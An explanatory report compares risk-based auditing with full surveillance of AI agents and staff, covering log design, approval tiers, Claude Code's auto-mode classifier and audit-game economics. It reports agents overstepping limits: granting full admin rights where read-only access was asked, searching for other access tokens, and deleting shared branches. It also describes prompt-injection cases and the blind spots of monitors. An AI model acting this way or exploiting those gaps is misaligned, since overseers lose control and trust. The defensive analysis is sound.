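# Risk-based auditing and continuous surveillance of AI agents and employees

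## What is the difference between auditing risky actions and watching everything?

Risk-based auditing and continuous surveillance are two ways for an organisation to keep track of what people and software do on its systems. In risk-based auditing, reviewers examine actions more closely the more harm they could do, and leave most low-risk actions unreviewed. In continuous surveillance, the organisation records and reviews all or nearly all activity, whatever its risk. An action is a single step that has an effect or discloses information, such as changing a permission or exporting a file. Employers have long used both methods on their staff, and now also use them on AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that act through tools by running commands, editing files, sending messages or calling other services. For example, an AI agent might read a customer's complaint, look up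 the order and issue a refund.

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to send a list of lapsed customers to a mailing firm. The agent uses her account and has her permissions. It reads her request and eleven old emails, queries the customer database, writes 4,000 names and addresses to a file, and uploads the file to a server whose address it found in one of the emails.

A risk-based audit would focus on the upload, because whoever wrote the rules had listed exports as high-risk, a category for actions that are hard to undo, send data out or change permissions. The record would show the time, account, file, destination and any approval. Someone on the security team would read that entry before the upload went through or in a review the next morning, and would probably never open the eleven emails.

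Continuous surveillance would record the whole afternoon, including the emails, the query, every draft of the file, and the manager's own keystrokes, browsing and messages before and after she gave the instruction. The export would be one entry among hundreds. Software would score all this as it arrived, and her boss might see the scores on a dashboard whether or not anything had gone wrong.

Suppose an attacker forged the email with the server's address. The upload entry would look much the same as it would for an honest mailing firm. The evidence of the forgery is in the email, which a narrow audit may not have kept. Total surveillance would have kept it, but a reviewer might not find it among all the other records.

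The case supplies an example for several terms:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One task that an agent carries out from start to finish | Everything from the manager's request to the finished upload |
| Trace | The ordered record of what an agent read, did and received during a run | The request, the emails, the query, the new file and the upload, in that order |
| Gate | An automatic check before an action runs, which lets it pass, blocks it or sends it for closer review | A rule holds back any upload of more than 1,000 customer records |
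| Approval prompt | A request that a person allow one action before it runs | A window asks the manager whether the agent may upload the file |
| Passive logging | Recording actions in the background without stopping or delaying them | The system notes the upload while the upload proceeds |
| Anomaly alert | A flag that software raises when logged activity departs from a rule or from the usual pattern | The security team gets a message because this account has never sent a file to that server |

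### Four choices behind the two labels

Risk-based auditing and continuous surveillance each combine four decisions that an organisation can make separately: what it records, what it reviews, whether it reviews before or after the action, and who may see the record.

Security standards treat recording and reviewing as different jobs. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, a page from the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, reproduces controls from a catalogue by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under one control, designated staff choose which types of event the system logs. Under another, the organisation decides how often to review those logs and adjusts the level of review when the risk changes. An organisation could satisfy both controls by logging almost everything and reviewing it only lightly.

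The content of each log entry matters as much as the number of entries. For an agent's actions, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the tool, its arguments, the source of the inputs, the permission the agent used, the identifier of any approval, and the time. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what auditors miss when logs contain less detail. A log may record that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data returned, so the auditor cannot tell what left the system. In another example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites the text, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the database query and the final email, the auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent worked around the rule.

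They also prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and none of the relevant log entries contains that field, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it records. For example, a company that says it logs everything still can't use its log to check the rule "no export without approval" if the log has no approval field.

Reviewing, in which a person or a model reads an entry and judges it, uses most of the resources. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, logging by fixed rules adds little overhead, while scanning content and asking a model for a judgement account for most of the delay. An organisation may be able to record every action but not to review each one carefully.

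A gate or an approval prompt can stop the customer file from leaving, but the agent has to wait. A review the next morning is too late to stop anything, but the reviewer can examine the whole run and compare it with records from other systems. But as Nian and colleagues point out, nobody can recreate evidence that the system never captured. Government guidance on agents tends to reserve human approval for high-impact actions. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a joint document that recommends approval for actions such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (data leaving the organisation's network).

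Access to the record gets less attention than the other three choices, but it may be the one employees feel most. A log that two investigators may open when an alert gives them grounds is very different from the same log on a line manager's screen. Security rules also restrict access, but they do so to protect the logs. Tarleton State University's *AU-9*, a policy on protecting audit information, makes the staff in charge of each system responsible for limiting log access to authorised people and systems, and for setting up alerts when anyone else gets in. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* explains that NIST limits who manages the logging because administrators whom the system also audits could switch it off or alter the entries.

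The same worry applies to an agent with broad permissions on the machine that stores its log. Nian and colleagues rank the defences. With no protection, anyone can change an entry unnoticed. An append-only log allows new entries but not deletions. A hash-chained log links each entry to the one before by a mathematical fingerprint, so changing one entry breaks every link after it. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the company that kept it.

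### Full recording with selective reading

Because recording and reviewing are separate choices, an organisation has a third option besides a narrow audit and total surveillance. It can record everything, let only a few people open the record, and review only the actions its rules flag and the steps that led to them.

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) built and tested a system of this kind in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. The system writes every event in a run to an append-only log that the agents cannot read or change. A gate made of fixed rules checks each action before the agent takes it. Some rules match a single action, such as a certain type of shell command, while others match a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's working text followed by an outbound transfer. When a rule fires, a second language model reads the pending action and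 the most recent records from the trace, then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious before it runs. If the combined verdicts result in a flag, the system blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

Auditing only risky actions reduced the number of model reviews from 8.15 per run to 2.33 on OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks, but it caught fewer of the harmful runs than reviewing every action did.

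Their simulated phishing attack illustrates why anyone would accept that drawback. A phishing email contains hidden instructions, and a chain of agents passes them along until one agent adds the attacker to a list of trusted senders. That edit is the clearest sign of harm. The first agent mostly sorts harmless alerts, so reading all of its work closely would cost money and reveal little. But once a reviewer notices the edit, the earlier steps become very useful because they lead back to the phishing email. A company that had recorded only the edit couldn't trace it to that email. The same is true of the forged email in the customer-file case.

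The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends human approval for high-impact actions as well as continuous monitoring of agents and comprehensive logging.

The third option is still closer to surveillance than it may appear, because the full log exists and someone with access can open it later for a purpose nobody mentioned when the logging began. The sales manager, whose emails are in the log, has to trust her employer to read it selectively. How far she can rely on that depends mostly on who controls access to the log.

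### A company with 10,000 runs a day

A hypothetical company makes percentages from tests easier to judge. Its agents complete 10,000 runs a day with about eight reviewable actions each, or about 80,000 actions a day, and 10 of the runs contain a harmful action. These figures are invented except for the eight actions per run, which is roughly based on the 8.15 reviews per run that Zhang and colleagues counted when their auditor examined every action.

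Reviewing each of the 80,000 actions for thirty seconds would take a person about 667 hours, a full working day for 83 people. In practice, then, a company that watches everything its agents do will have a model do most of the watching. This also costs money, charged by the token, a fragment of a word. At the usage Zhang and colleagues measured, reviewing every action would use about 478 million tokens a day at this company, and their selective system would use about 146 million.

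Three rates describe how well any such check performs. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which here is 10 runs in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that a check lets through. A check that catches 8 of the 10 harmful runs has a miss rate of 20 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a check flags or blocks. If it is 1 percent, the check flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless runs.

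With these numbers, the company flags about 108 runs a day, of which 8 are harmful. A reviewer will find nothing wrong in roughly twelve out of every thirteen flagged runs. This happens even with a decent check, because harm is so rare here that a small false-positive rate, applied to thousands of harmless runs, produces far more false alarms than true ones.

Test results can hide this, because researchers need many harmful examples to measure how well a check works. In the test set that Zhang and colleagues used, 81 of the 149 runs were unsafe, a base rate of 54 percent. The same imaginary check would flag about 65 of those harmful runs and perhaps one harmless one, so nearly every flag would be right. The results differ only because the base rate has changed, since the miss rate and the false-positive rate are the same in both settings.

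A rate is also hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it is per run or per action. If each harmful run contains exactly one harmful action, then one action in 8,000 is harmful, and a false-positive rate of 1 percent *per action* means about 800 false alarms a day instead of 100.

### Why employees and agents belong together

An agent's log is often also a record of the person who instructed it. The trace of the customer export contains the sales manager's request in her own words, her old correspondence, and the hour at which she was working. Security standards require this link between agent and user. Under NIST's user identification requirements, organisations give each user a unique identity and associate it with the processes acting on the user's behalf. The catalogue that FedRAMP reproduces likewise calls for evidence that an individual, or a process acting for that individual,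 performed a given action. A company that intends to watch only its agents will therefore also collect a good deal of information about its staff. How much of that information it may legally keep is a separate question.

We still need to keep evidence about employees separate from evidence about AI agents. A finding that monitoring makes clerks anxious doesn't show how many harmful runs a gate misses, and a gate's benchmark score can't predict what employees will do once they know someone is reading their messages.

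Employee monitoring is already common, though the numbers depend heavily on the question asked. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that 69 percent of US workers in a 2024 survey said they were electronically monitored in some way, while about 42 percent of employees in a larger survey from early 2025 said technology tracked their work performance. In the EU, the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that 37 percent of workers had their working hours tracked automatically and 14 percent were monitored by camera. ITPro's *Big Brother is watching* cites a 2026 figure from a vendor, Owl Labs, that 59 percent of UK employees call themselves closely monitored. All of these figures include only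 the monitoring that workers know about or suspect.

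## Which actions should an auditor look at first?

A company whose agents take 80,000 actions a day has to decide which actions to examine closely. It can make most of these decisions by asking whether anyone can undo the action, whether the action sends something outside the organisation, how sensitive the data is, whether the action changes permissions or weakens the logs, and whether anyone authorised it.

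A late review is of little use if nobody can undo the action. If an agent overwrites a paragraph in a document that keeps old versions, a reviewer can restore the text a week later, but if it deletes rows from a live database with no backup, the reviewer can only work out how it happened.

Sending data out is also usually irreversible, because an organisation can't recall a file from a server it doesn't control. But an auditor can't tell whether an action sends data out until the organisation has defined what counts as outside. A payroll firm that holds every employee's bank details under contract may count as inside, while the company's own public website counts as outside for confidential material.

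Two actions that otherwise look identical can differ in risk because one involves more sensitive data, as when a salary list and a lunch menu are sent to the same address in the same way. Sensitive data can also make an action risky even when nothing is sent out. By default, the AI company Anthropic blocks its coding agent, Claude Code, from printing a working password or access token into a file or its own transcript.

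Changing permissions often does no immediate harm. Adding an attacker to a list of trusted senders matters because the attacker's later messages will get through. Similarly, nobody may notice that a log has been switched off until they need it.

Authorisation is the hardest of the five to judge because it depends on what somebody meant. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) breaks the judgement into smaller questions. For each action an agent proposes, a language model determines whether the user wants an action or is only chatting, whether the goal is clear, whether the action risks irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the details match the request. The model must choose its answers from a fixed list, and fixed rules turn them into a decision to allow or deny the action.

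In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While checking her past transactions, the agent reads a note in which an attacker, Eve, poses as Alice and tells it to send the money to Eve. The payment tool suits Alice's request, but she never named Eve, so the rules deny the transfer. An auditor who asked only whether the agent had permission to make payments would have approved the transfer.

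This arrangement lets an auditor trace a bad decision to one wrong answer, but the answers can still vary between runs. Ma and colleagues put 50 requests through the system 20 times each, and only 42 percent of the requests got the same final decision every time.

An organisation still has to use the answers to set priorities. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), researchers had a model grade flagged sessions on two scales. One measured harm from 0 to 10, with overwriting a scratch file at 0, deleting rows from a production database at 7 and leaking a company's entire source code at 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Keeping the two scores separate helps an auditor, because a drastic action calls for a different conversation if someone plainly requested it than if nobody did. If time is short, the auditor should review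 the unrequested drastic actions first.

### Exports, outside calls and permission changes

Three classes of action recur in these schemes. For each, the table lists what a log entry would need besides the time and the run, and a simple rule for sending the action to a reviewer.

| Action | What the log entry must hold | A plain trigger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data export | The account and the person behind it, the source and sensitivity of the data, the number of records, the full destination, whether that destination was public or private at the time, any approval | Flag any transfer of customer records to a destination that is not on the trusted list |
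| Call to an outside service | The tool, the full address, whether the call fetches or sends, the content sent, the password or token used, where the agent found the address, the response | Flag any call that sends content to an unlisted service, or that downloads a program and runs it |
| Change of policy or permissions | Who made the change, who gains access, the old and new settings, the systems affected, the expiry date, the request behind it, any approval | Flag any new grant of access, any edit to a trusted list and any change to logging |

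All three rules will flag harmless work. The export rule would flag the sales manager's first use of her mailing firm, and it would flag a nightly backup after someone moved it to a new storage provider. A reviewer could clear both by checking each destination against a contract.

The risk of uploading code depends largely on the destination. Programmers keep code in repositories, shared stores that record every version, and "push" their changes to them. Pushing files to the team's private repository is routine, but the same command leaks the company's code if the repository is public. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic check therefore looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push runs. If it can't determine this, it applies its other rules to the content and doesn't block the push just because the destination's status is unknown.

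The default settings that Anthropic documents allow confidential material to go to a private repository, but they don't allow passwords or personal data to go there just because the repository is private.

A rule about uploads would also miss some exports. An agent might edit a build script so that the script sends out a password the next time it runs, or it might post a link to a diagram-sharing site with the whole diagram contained in the web address. Anthropic blocks both by default, and it blocks the build script edit when the agent saves or pushes it, before the script can send the password.

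Calls to outside services are harder to police by volume, because ordinary work involves many of them. An agent that installs a common software package contacts a public server and downloads a program, so it could trigger the rule in the table. Anthropic allows the installation by default if the project's files already list the package, but blocks the agent from using a public server if the company has told it to use an internal one.

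Passwords and tokens need the same kind of check. An agent may send the payment provider's access token to the payment provider, but sending it anywhere else is a leak. An auditor can't tell these cases apart if the log only records "called an outside service, used a token", so the entry needs to include the full address and which token was used.

Permission changes are less frequent, and many are routine, such as giving a new employee access to the shared calendar. The reviewer should compare what someone asked for with what the agent granted. Anthropic reports an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account. An automatic check blocked the change. A reviewer could have seen the problem from a log entry showing the old and new settings, but not from one that read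 "billing access granted".

Changes to the checks belong in this class. Claude Code's default rules stop the agent from disabling a security test, approving its own proposed code changes or editing the stored transcripts of its sessions, though it can read those transcripts.

### Rules about one event and rules about a sequence

The trigger rules in the table are single-event rules, meaning software can apply each one to a single log entry. They need few resources to run and are easy to explain, but they miss harmful combinations of steps that are each harmless on their own.

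The standard example is reading sensitive data and then sending it out. At 2:02 an agent opens the customer database, which its job requires. At 2:09 it posts a file to an outside service that the company uses every day. A rule that checks single events would allow both steps, so the auditor needs a rule that links them. Nian and colleagues give a machine-checkable rule of this kind, under which an agent that has accessed a certain class of data may make no outside call until it has removed the sensitive parts.

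Software can apply that rule only if the database entry states the class of data, both entries carry the same run number, and their order is certain. If the agent removed names and addresses between the two entries, the log must also record that step, or a compliant run will look like a violation.

Sequence rules can also add up small actions. A gate that holds back any upload of more than 1,000 customer records will pass ten uploads of 400 each, which together contain all 4,000 of the sales manager's lapsed customers. A rule that applies the same limit to the total uploaded in one run would stop the third upload, which would bring the total to 1,200.

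This rule produces more false alarms. Once an agent has read one customer's address, the rule treats every later outside call in that run as suspect, even a weather check. An organisation can limit false alarms by having the rule expire after some time or by comparing the content sent with the content read. But the sooner the rule expires, the easier it is for an attacker to wait until it does. A rule confined to one run also misses cases where one agent saves the data to a shared folder and another sends it out the next day.

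Earlier steps can show that an action was acceptable, not only that it was wrong. By default, Claude Code may delete a computing job it created earlier in the same session, but it is blocked from a similar deletion of somebody else's job. The command alone doesn't show who owns the job.

### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks before most commands and file changes, and developers tire of answering. Auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, sorts these actions for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take.

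In auto mode, tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run immediately. So do commands the developer has approved in advance, unless the approval covers every command. Many developers had given the agent this blanket permission just to stop it from asking. Auto mode suspends such permissions because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, on the reasoning that version control keeps the earlier text, so a developer can review the edits later and reverse them. This applies the reversibility test to a whole class of actions rather than to each edit.

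Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether to allow the action. This includes system commands, web requests, connections to other services and edits outside the project. The classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If the quick decision is to block, it processes the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision.

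Anthropic sorted the default block rules into four groups:

- Destroying or leaking data, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data outside.
- Weakening security, such as disabling logs, installing a way back into the system or editing the agent's own permissions.
- Trusting something without good reason, such as running code from an unknown repository, searching password stores for one that works, or sending data to a service the user never named.
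- Bypassing review or affecting other people, such as releasing software to live systems or changing jobs that the agent did not create.

The list keeps changing. It began with more than twenty rules, and Anthropic now documents over forty kinds of blocked action. At least one rule has loosened. The original design treated pushing straight to a project's main branch as bypassing review, but the current default allows it, subject to checks on the content.

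A developer can clear many blocks by explicitly asking for the exact action. Anthropic gives the example that "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, while "clean up the repo" does not. An absolute rule blocks sending data outside even when the developer asks for it, so a developer who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

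The rules are this strict because of real mistakes. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Authorisation remains the weak point even with these rules. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent.

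The classifier is also deliberately given an incomplete record. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, because they could contain an attacker's hidden instructions. The drawback is that the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

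The same design limits how well auto mode can assess sequences of actions. When Claude Code itself sends a case to the classifier, it leaves out read-only steps such as opening a file. The classifier then has to assess an upload using only the upload itself, the user's request and whatever the other commands reveal. It may have no evidence that the agent opened a salary list five minutes earlier. An auditor who reads the full trace afterwards can link the upload to the salary list.

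After a block, the agent receives a reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, decisions go back to the developer. Each refusal generally identifies the rule that caused it, so a reviewer can look for rules that block actions they shouldn't. Anthropic notes that repeated refusals for one destination usually mean nobody has configured the system to trust it.

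### Three tiers of human approval

Auto mode decides whether an action needs a person at all. A bank's security team also has to decide which person, and how much that person must put in writing. Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose three tiers for agents that help investigate attacks on financial firms:

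| Tier | Actions | What must exist before the action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible work such as looking up a threat, sorting alerts, summarising, or searching permitted records | Nothing, as the agent acts alone |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible steps to contain an attack, draft notices to a regulator, and actions that depend on the agent's confidence | An analyst's countersignature |
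| 3 | Severe or hard-to-reverse actions, and any that affect customers, bind the firm legally or have side effects | Explicit approval from a named person, with a recorded reason |

The tier depends on the type of action, the severity of the finding behind it, the agent's confidence in that finding, and whether anyone can reverse the action. The log records the tier and the reasons for choosing it.

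In one worked example, an email that appears to come from a client requests a transfer of €184,000. The agent compares the email's language with the client's usual style, looks up the sender's domain and concludes that someone is probably impersonating the client. It rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71 out of 1. It proposes to hold the payment and draft a notice under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. Both steps are reversible, but the medium severity and moderate confidence put the case in tier 2, so the agent waits for an analyst to sign.

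The tiers are a way to allocate people's limited time. Tier 3 also requires a written reason, which an auditor can examine months later, when the person who approved the action may have forgotten it.

However, the design lets the main agent choose the tier, which looks risky. An agent fooled by a forged email might also underrate the severity of its own proposal and send it to the tier that nobody reviews. Claude Code's designers avoided a similar problem by hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier. The financial design has other safeguards, including permission limits that the agents can't widen and a scan for hidden instructions, but fixed rules that set a minimum tier for each type of action would make it safer.

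Nobody has yet shown how well the tiers work in practice. Fatouros and colleagues set a target of at least 0.9 for sorting actions correctly, on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, but they had not run the test.

### What turns a log entry into evidence

A reviewer who flags an action still has to show what happened. The log entry therefore needs to record the action's full arguments (the exact details the agent gave the tool), the time, who was behind it, and the policy decision. It also needs to be protected against tampering.

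An action's full arguments matter because the harm is often in one of them. For example, "sent money" describes both the refund to Bob and the theft by Eve. The time of each step matters because every sequence rule depends on the order of steps.

It is harder to identify who acted when the work is done by an agent rather than a clerk. The manager gave the instruction, the agent carried it out with her account, and it may have handed part of the job to another agent. Fatouros and colleagues attach one fixed record to each piece of work. The record lists the organisation, the user, her role, the tools and data she may use, an expiry time, and whether the work began with a chat, an alert or a schedule. If the record is missing, the system refuses access. Recording how the work began is useful because an action the agent took on a schedule at 3 a.m. leads an investigator to different people than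 one the manager asked for.

The policy decision should include the outcome, the rule that applied, and the rule's version. If a company loosens a rule in June, an auditor reviewing a May action in September needs to know which version allowed it.

To protect the log from tampering, the financial design also has people correct a mistake by adding a new entry that points to the original, instead of editing it, so both remain visible. Where possible, the log stores references to sensitive evidence instead of copies, which keeps a client's emails from spreading through the audit system. The company has to keep the original emails at least as long as the log, because auditors can't follow a reference to an email that has been deleted.

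Nian and colleagues offer some evidence that software can collect all this while it checks actions. They used a gate called Aegis, which records each call's tool name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, and signs the records. It also records who made the call, but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it.

The gate blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, reviewers at the company with 80,000 actions a day would face about 960 false alarms daily, but the test is too small to show whether the rate would hold there. The researchers chose the attacks by hand, and even if the 48 had been a random sample, blocking all of them would not rule out a miss rate of about 6 percent. They also built the tool themselves, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The test shows that detailed, signed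 records are feasible, but not how accurate the gate would be in daily use.

### How internal auditors already rank risks

Internal auditors have long had to choose what to examine, but they usually rank parts of an organisation, such as payroll or purchasing, rather than single actions. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets their professional standards. Its *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* explains that the head of internal audit must base the plan on an assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks. The head of internal audit must repeat this assessment at least once a year, with input from the board and senior managers. The plan must consider fraud, IT governance, the compliance programme and other high-risk areas.

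The auditors learn how the organisation works, list everything they could examine, and rank the risks. They check which of those risks other teams already cover and estimate the staff they need. Then they propose a plan to the board. The guide treats the yearly assessment as a minimum and recommends more frequent or even continuous reassessment because risks change quickly.

According to *A chance to reframe Internal Audit*, a summary by the accounting firm PwC, the standards now also require auditors to tell the board about any high-risk area that the plan omits and how limited resources affect coverage. An organisation that audits its agents selectively could do the same by having its security team give management a written list of the actions that nobody reviews. With auto mode, the list would begin with most file reads and edits inside the project folder.

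The principle of auditor independence also applies to audits of AI agents. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require the board to protect auditors from interference, and treat it as a problem when the head of audit supervises an audit of an area they also run. By the same principle, an agent should not choose the level of review for its own actions, and an auditor who writes the trigger rules should not certify that they work.

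An auditor can tell roughly from a clerk's job title what the clerk can do and what temptations the work offers. But an agent takes on the permissions of whoever gives it a task, so the same agent may be harmless when working for one user and able to move money when working for another. The auditor therefore has to rank each combination of agent, user and tools.

Agents and employees also cause harm for different reasons. Fraud examiners look for motive and opportunity. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, an attacker's hidden instructions redirect it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Overeagerness has no close match in a fraud checklist. In one logged incident, an agent lacked the right access for a task and, instead of asking for it, searched the system's settings for other access tokens it could use. An examiner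 looking for a motive would not have found one, because the agent had nothing to gain.

An auditor can interview a clerk and check the answers against the files. An AI agent will also explain its actions when asked, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, so the auditor has to rely more on the recorded actions.

The biggest difference between auditing AI agents and auditing employees is how often risks need to be reassessed. A company might reassess its purchasing department every spring and miss little, but an agent can gain a new tool or a newer model in an afternoon, and either change may make last month's ranking wrong. Auditors can still use the yearly plan to choose which agents and departments to focus on, but someone should review the trigger rules whenever an agent's tools, permissions or model change.

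## How often should actions be checked, and should some be chosen at random?

An auditor who ranks actions by risk knows where to start, but still has to decide how many actions to check and whether to check any of the lowest-ranked ones. Economists have studied the same problem in tax returns, speeding and hospital records. Most of their answers assume that people weigh the gain from breaking a rule against the chance of getting caught, which describes some employees fairly well but AI agents poorly.

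### When does a violation stop paying?

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offence like any other economic choice. A person commits it if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Call the gain from a violation G, the penalty F, and the chance of detection and punishment p. Someone who cares only about the average outcome expects to come out ahead by G − pF, so a violation doesn't pay when

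p × F > G, or equivalently p > G / F.

Suppose an employee could sell a customer list for €500, and the penalty, mostly the loss of her job, would cost her €10,000. The threshold is 500 / 10,000, or 5 percent. If her employer also took back the €500, the threshold would fall to 4.8 percent.

The 5 percent is the chance of getting caught, which is lower than the chance of being checked. If reviewers miss a fifth of the violations they examine, they have to check 6.25 percent of exports to catch 5 percent of the bad ones. The rate of checks can influence the employee's decision only if the employee knows roughly what it is.

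With the penalty fixed at €10,000, the threshold depends on what the employee stands to gain:

| Gain from one violation | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| €20 | 0.2 percent |
| €500 | 5 percent |
| €5,000 | 50 percent |
| €15,000 | No rate is high enough |

Auditing all actions at the same rate would therefore waste effort on the first row and fail on the third. In the last row, the employee would still gain overall even if the auditor caught her every time, so the company needs a gate.

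Under the formula, an employer can also check less often without weakening deterrence if it raises the penalty. A 0.5 percent chance of losing €100,000 deters a risk-neutral person as well as a 5 percent chance of losing €10,000, and requires a tenth as many checks. Becker takes this reasoning to its limit, where detection is very rare and punishment very harsh, and suggests that it may explain the severe sentences and low conviction rates of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and America.

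An employer can't go nearly that far. Dismissal is usually the worst it can do, and someone who is about to leave anyway may not mind it much. Harsh penalties can also do harm. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a hospital where high fines create a bad working atmosphere and make staff less productive.

Becker shows that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of detection, while people who dislike it respond more to a heavier penalty. He cites two studies of seven types of serious crime in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the penalty. Crime figures from the 1960s are a weak guide to what office workers do with customer lists, but they give an employer some reason to spend money on checks before making penalties harsher.

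### Why a heavier penalty can lead to fewer audits

Becker's condition treats the audit rate as a fixed number. In practice auditors choose how often to check, and they have little reason to keep checking if they believe everyone is honest. The inspection game, a standard model in game theory, lets both the auditor and the person or agent being audited choose what to do.

Suppose each check costs the employer €50, an undetected violation costs it €2,500, and a check always catches a violation in time to prevent the loss. The employee's gain and penalty are the same as before.

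| | The auditor checks | The auditor doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| The employee complies | Employee €0, employer −€50 | Employee €0, employer €0 |
| The employee violates the rule | Employee −€9,500, employer −€50 | Employee +€500, employer −€2,500 |

The only stable outcome is for both the auditor and the employee to choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other no reason to change. If the auditor never checked, the employee would sell the list, and the auditor would then want to check. If the auditor always checked, the employee would comply, and the checks would waste money.

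The employee is indifferent between complying and violating when the expected penalty equals the gain from a violation, which happens when the auditor checks 5 percent of the time. The employer is indifferent between checking and not checking when the cost of a check equals the expected loss from skipping it. If q is the chance of a violation, then 50 = 2,500 × q, so q is 2 percent.

If the employer doubles the penalty to €20,000, the audit rate that leaves the employee indifferent falls to 2.5 percent, but the violation rate stays at 2 percent because the penalty doesn't appear in the employer's equation. The employer checks less often, which offsets the deterrent effect of the higher penalty. Spengler (2012) summarises the same result in the version of this game associated with the political scientist George Tsebelis, where a higher penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged.

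*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that the violation rate doesn't depend on the offender's gain either, and calls this result a paradox that undermines deterrence policy. The paper re-examines the problem with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well spread through a population.

In the simple model, the violation rate would fall to 1 percent if a check cost €25 instead of €50, so cheaper automatic review could reduce violations even if the audit rate stayed the same. The penalty also affects the violation rate if the employer benefits from it. An employer that recovered €2,500 from every violator it caught would have more reason to check, and the rate would again fall to 1 percent.

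The paradox also depends on the two sides choosing at the same time. Suppose the employer announces that it will check slightly more than 5 percent of exports, and employees believe it. The expected penalty then outweighs the gain from selling the list, so a rational employee complies. The checks cost the employer about €2.50 per export on average, compared with an expected cost of €50 per export without the announcement, whether or not it checks. With the announcement, a heavier penalty is useful again because it lowers the rate the employer has to announce.

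The promise is hard to keep because once everyone complies, each check looks like a waste of €50, and a busy security team will be tempted to skip some. The announcement is easier to believe if software draws the sample and sends it to reviewers, and nobody can shrink the sample in a quiet month.

### Spreading a limited budget over many kinds of action

Unlike the auditor discussed so far, a real auditor has many kinds of action to check, and an employee who wants to do harm can pick whichever gets the least attention. Blocki and colleagues model this as an audit game. The auditor can check only one of several possible targets, such as accesses to patient records. She announces the probability of checking each target and the size of the punishment. The employee sees both and chooses the most attractive target.

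An example with invented figures shows what the auditor should do. A salary file is worth €1,000 to a dishonest employee, a customer list €500, and an internal phone directory €50. The auditor can check one of the three each day. If she catches him, he gets nothing and pays a €1,000 penalty.

If she ranks the files by harm, she might check the salary file every day. The employee then takes the customer list and keeps €500 without any risk. If she instead chooses at random which file to check each day, she needs to check the salary file on just over half of days, the customer list on just over a third and the phone directory on about 5 percent. These add up to roughly 89 percent of her days, so one check a day is enough to deter all three thefts, with a little time to spare.

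Blocki and colleagues assume that the employee knows how likely each action is to be checked, either from watching the auditor or because the auditor has published the probabilities. They compare this to cryptography, where a good method stays secure even when everyone knows how it works. A company can tell its staff that it checks a third of customer exports, as long as nobody can find out in advance which third. It should choose which actions to check after they have happened, because an employee who knows that today's check will cover the salary file can safely take the customer list.

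Real audit teams are less flexible than the auditor in the example. A payments specialist may not be able to judge access to health records. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors, each limited to certain targets, and allows a different punishment for each target.

### A hospital with 30,000 alerts a day

In *Get Your Workload in Order*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Hospitals give staff wide access to patient records because a doctor may need any record in an emergency. On a typical workday at Vanderbilt, staff opened records about 1.8 million times, and the monitoring system raised more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers could investigate.

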